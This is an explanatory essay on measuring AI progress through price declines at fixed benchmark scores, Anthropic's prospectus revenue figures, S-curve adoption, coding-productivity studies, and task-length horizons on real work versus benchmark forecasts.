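### The price of a fixed score

The simplest way to price AI is to pick a test score and track the lowest cost of reaching it. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, about 1/725 as much (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) applies the method to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and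 finds that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

Like effective compute, this measure only requires us to know when two models score equally well, so it doesn't matter how the scores are spaced. But the cost of reaching any one score falls more slowly over time. According to Roodman and Bye, it falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score, and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new score can briefly charge a premium, until rivals catch up. An average of 13-fold a year therefore depends on the mix of new and old scores it includes.

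Epoch AI had earlier tracked the price per token, and its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported drops of more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the rates from that study as 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of only 5- to 10-fold a year for the models that offered the best performance for their price.

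| Study | What stays fixed | Price of | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Benchmark score | A token | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Roodman | Benchmark score | A test question | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | A benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Position on a combined capability scale | A token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

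Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figure is lower than Epoch's earlier one. They used far more models per benchmark, counted the tokens each model used, and left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Counting tokens matters because reasoning models generate so many of them. If the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $1 while the typical answer grows from 500 tokens to 5,000, each answer still costs half a cent.

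They also found that the cost of running the newest frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Last year's performance can still get cheaper during that time, because the rising cost comes from buyers of the best performance paying for larger models and longer reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the team held the cost of running the test fixed.

Prices can fall because methods improve, but also because profit margins shrink or chips get cheaper. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition keeps their prices near cost. After allowing for cheaper chips, they attributed a price fall of about threefold per year to better methods.

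### Pricing everything on sale

Zhu's figure is much lower than the others because he wanted a price index like those statistical agencies publish, which has to cover the whole market. He matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale he estimated from benchmark scores, much as Epoch estimates its capability index.

Agencies often follow the price of each product from month to month. On that method, AI got only about 7 per cent cheaper a year. But companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. They bring out a better one at a similar price, which the method doesn't record as a price cut. Zhu therefore fitted

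log price = α + β × capability + (effect of the month),

where β is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The effect of the month then gives the change in price at constant capability, which was a fall of about 40 per cent a year. All of it came from better models, since the average posted price rose slightly. Half of the fall arrived in February and September 2025, when companies released several cheap and capable models, and from January to July 2026 the index didn't fall at all.

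This method also has the problem of unequal intervals. Zhu flagged six of his ten main benchmarks because their results were consistent with models having seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.998) but changed the distances between them. When he took the capability estimates at face value, the annual fall in price shrank from 59 per cent to 32 per cent. A quality-adjusted price index therefore still depends on the spacing of a capability scale, even though it is expressed in dollars.

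The price per completed task would be more useful than the price per token. Zhu reported a per-task result in August 2026 but withdrew it in November. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used per task, taken that summer, and had applied it to all earlier months. The intervals for his per-task estimates all included zero, so we can't tell from his data whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. We also can't use his data to test Epoch's 13-fold figure, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices.

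Epoch's measure counts tokens, but it assumes that buyers always switch to the cheapest model. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that Epoch concedes real users don't do this and so save less, and that it also warns developers may train models for the tests.

### What a finished job costs

One reader of Roodman and Bye's post objected that it gives the price of thinking, while a business also pays for retries and for the person who approves the output. The reader expected the price of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly.

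Redwood Research estimates that when frontier models attempt tasks at their 50 per cent horizon, each attempt costs about 3 per cent of what a person would cost. Suppose a person does a job for $1,000, an AI attempts it for $30 and succeeds half the time, and checking each attempt takes $100 of an employee's time. A usable result then takes two attempts on average and costs 2 × (30 + 100) = $260. If the price of the AI falls 13-fold, the total falls only to about $205. If the price stays the same but the model succeeds nine times in ten, the total falls to about $144, so this buyer saves more from the improvement in reliability than from the price cut.

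We can also use human wages to price tasks that no earlier model could do. Before AI could do this job, the cheapest option was to pay a person $1,000, so we can use that as the starting price and record a fall to $260 in the year AI became able to do it. Economists do something similar when they estimate the price at which nobody would have bought a new product. But the starting price becomes speculative for a task that no person could do either, such as proving a conjecture when every mathematician who tried had failed.

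### Anthropic's accounts

Revenue can be measured without a capability scale. Developers have often quoted a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company's revenue grows tenfold over a year, its final run rate is about 2.6 times what it earned that year, so run rates and annual revenue shouldn't go on the same chart.

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in a prospectus for its stock-market listing. US rules require auditors to check the annual figures in such a filing, though usually not the half-year ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives these figures from it:

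| Period | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | $0.6 billion |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 times | $3.0 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 11.9 times | $8.1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 14 times | $0.7 billion |

The annual growth factor rose, so growth up to mid-2026 was slightly faster than exponential. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, the company earned $11.56 billion of that half-year's revenue in the second quarter, about 2.4 times as much as in the first. At that pace, revenue would grow 36-fold in a year. But growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), though he expects it to have picked up again since.

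The growth also has to slow eventually. If revenue kept growing 11.9-fold a year from its 2025 level, it would reach about $650 billion in 2027, $7.7 trillion in 2028 and $92 trillion in 2029, which is most of what the world economy produces in a year.

### Better models, more customers or lower prices

Anthropic's revenue could have grown because its models improved, more companies heard about them, it changed its prices, or investors subsidized customers' use.

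Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026. Some of them were existing customers who had started to spend more. Anthropic also put its net revenue retention at about 900 per cent. As this figure is usually defined, it means that last year's customers were together spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. If total revenue grew about 14-fold over the same period, these customers accounted for roughly nine of every fourteen dollars.

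Most of the growth therefore came from existing customers spending more, which counts against the idea that Anthropic was only finding new buyers for an unchanged product. But customers mostly pay by usage, so their bills rise if they give Claude more work, choose a more expensive model, or switch to a new model that writes more tokens to do the same work. A customer that moves its spending from a rival also raises Anthropic's revenue without doing anything new with AI.

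Lower prices can raise or reduce revenue. If a company halves its price and customers buy three times as much, revenue rises by half. If they buy only 1.5 times as much, revenue falls by a quarter, even though they are getting more work done.

People often object that subsidies distort price trends as well as revenue. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's post asked how much of the fall in prices happened only because AI companies can afford to make losses. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $2.76 for every dollar it took in, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement. In the first half of 2026 it spent $1.04. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) puts the headline loss for that half-year at $80.7 billion, but this is mostly an accounting charge that arose because the company's valuation went up. Growing subsidies therefore can't explain Anthropic's growth in 2026. Its earlier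 losses don't prove that it sold its services below cost, since they include the cost of developing new models.

Anthropic's revenue has also grown faster than its spending on computation, so each dollar spent on computation now brings in more revenue. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that this spending has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Revenue could be growing faster because the models are more valuable or because the company uses its chips better, and the accounts don't separate the two.

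### Why adoption follows an S-curve

Suppose that M companies could use a product and N already do. If companies mostly adopt it after seeing others benefit, the number of users grows as

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M),

where r is the initial growth rate. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When half of the companies have adopted the product, the growth rate has halved, because half of the companies that could learn from a user are users themselves. The solution to this equation is the logistic curve.

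If all AI developers stopped improving their models tomorrow, revenue would still rise for a while as companies that hadn't yet tried AI took it up. Exponential revenue growth is therefore weak evidence that the technology is improving exponentially, and a slowdown in that growth would be equally weak evidence that the technology has stopped improving.

Anthropic may already be past the fast early stage of growth among the largest American companies. More than half of the Fortune 500 spend at least $100,000 a year with it, so that number can't double again. Total revenue can still double, because spending has no such limit. About 1,900 customers spend at least $1 million and about 250 at least $10 million, and each group could follow its own S-curve later. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that the company warns investors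 that its growth rate could decline.

### Faster coding, slower releases

Neither prices nor revenue measures how much work customers complete. METR measured AI's effect on working time directly in a trial published in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

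That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who already knew their code well. METR's second study may understate the speed-up, so we can't tell from it how much has changed. But the first trial showed that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up, which is a reason to measure finished work instead of asking them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. These figures are less contradictory than they look. Before a team can release a program, somebody has to decide what it should do, review the code, test it and deal with complaints. If writing code takes 36 per cent of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes

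0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of the original time, so the team completes 1.3 times as many releases. Even if the code wrote itself instantly, the team would complete only about 1.6 times as many. This is only an illustration, since more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, and some of the extra code may be worthless.

A bottleneck like this can keep a large gain in coding speed from showing up in releases for years, and releases can then rise quickly once the rest of the work speeds up. If AI later made the other 64 per cent of the work 2.8 times as fast too, releases would rise from 1.3 to 2.8 times the original number. A chart of releases would show a sudden acceleration, even though AI had improved just as much at coding in the earlier period, when releases hardly rose. Releases are the measure to use for AI's effect on the economy, but anticipating such a jump requires tracking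 each part of the job separately.

### Task lengths on real work

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, compares benchmark forecasts with data from inside two AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly data from January to July on how often its AI agents succeeded at research tasks of different lengths. It extended the series in November, and Google published a similar chart for a single period. Naam uses these data to put the 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time, at 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

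He then predicts the horizons from the models' ECI scores, using the past relation between the index and METR's measure. He gets roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long.

If the gap stayed constant, real work would follow the benchmark trend with a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If the horizon on real work doubled only once a year, five doublings would take five years. But five months is a very short record, and METR's series has had slow and fast stretches of that length.

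Part of the gap arises because the companies and METR time different people. METR times newcomers to the code, who are much slower than its maintainers, and Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. Dividing 33 by ten leaves a factor of about three, which is much less alarming but still needs an explanation.

The 80 per cent bar could supply one. Every task on METR's benchmark has a solution, but some requests people make at work are ambiguous or impossible. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours on requests that can be completed, with the same slope of 0.6 per doubling as in the earlier example. Its 80 per cent horizon over all requests depends heavily on how many of them can't be completed.

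| Hopeless requests | Success needed on the rest | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 97 minutes |
| 10% | 89% | 43 minutes |
| 15% | 94% | 20 minutes |
| 19% | 99% | 3 minutes |

If 20 per cent of requests are hopeless, no horizon exists, however capable the model is. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for unsolvable requests and for faults in the tools its agents use, and he finds that his conclusions hardly change. But near the 20 per cent limit, a small error in this allowance changes the horizon several-fold, so a comparison at 50 per cent would be more reliable.

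The choice of tasks could also distort the growth rate. Researchers are likely to give a better model harder work. If two-hour requests have gone from routine to subtle since last year, the success rate on them may stay flat even though the model has improved a great deal. The bias can also run the other way, because people don't bother to delegate tasks they expect the AI to fail.

The number of tasks a company counts as completed also depends on how it treats those that needed human help. An employee who corrects an agent twice during a four-hour task may still save three hours. Counting the task as a success overstates what the agent can do alone, but its contribution is understated if the task is counted as a failure. The time horizon is meant to measure work done without help, while employers mostly care about the hours saved.

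Other evidence from real work gives Naam some support. In November 2026 Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of them top its capabilities index. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member had earlier asked an AI agent to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter and website. It managed part of the job but handled the footnotes badly, and he gave it only a 50 per cent chance of doing the whole task by mid-2028. Yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report from April 2026 with evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. The time a task takes a person may predict fairly well which coding problems an AI can solve, but it is a poor guide across different kinds of work if a system that can do weeks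 of programming still mishandles footnotes.

To find out how much of Naam's gap comes from the choice of tasks, a company such as OpenAI or Google could save a random sample of this year's requests, including those that failed, and give them to each later model. If success on that fixed sample rises much faster than success on new requests, employees have been giving the models harder work.
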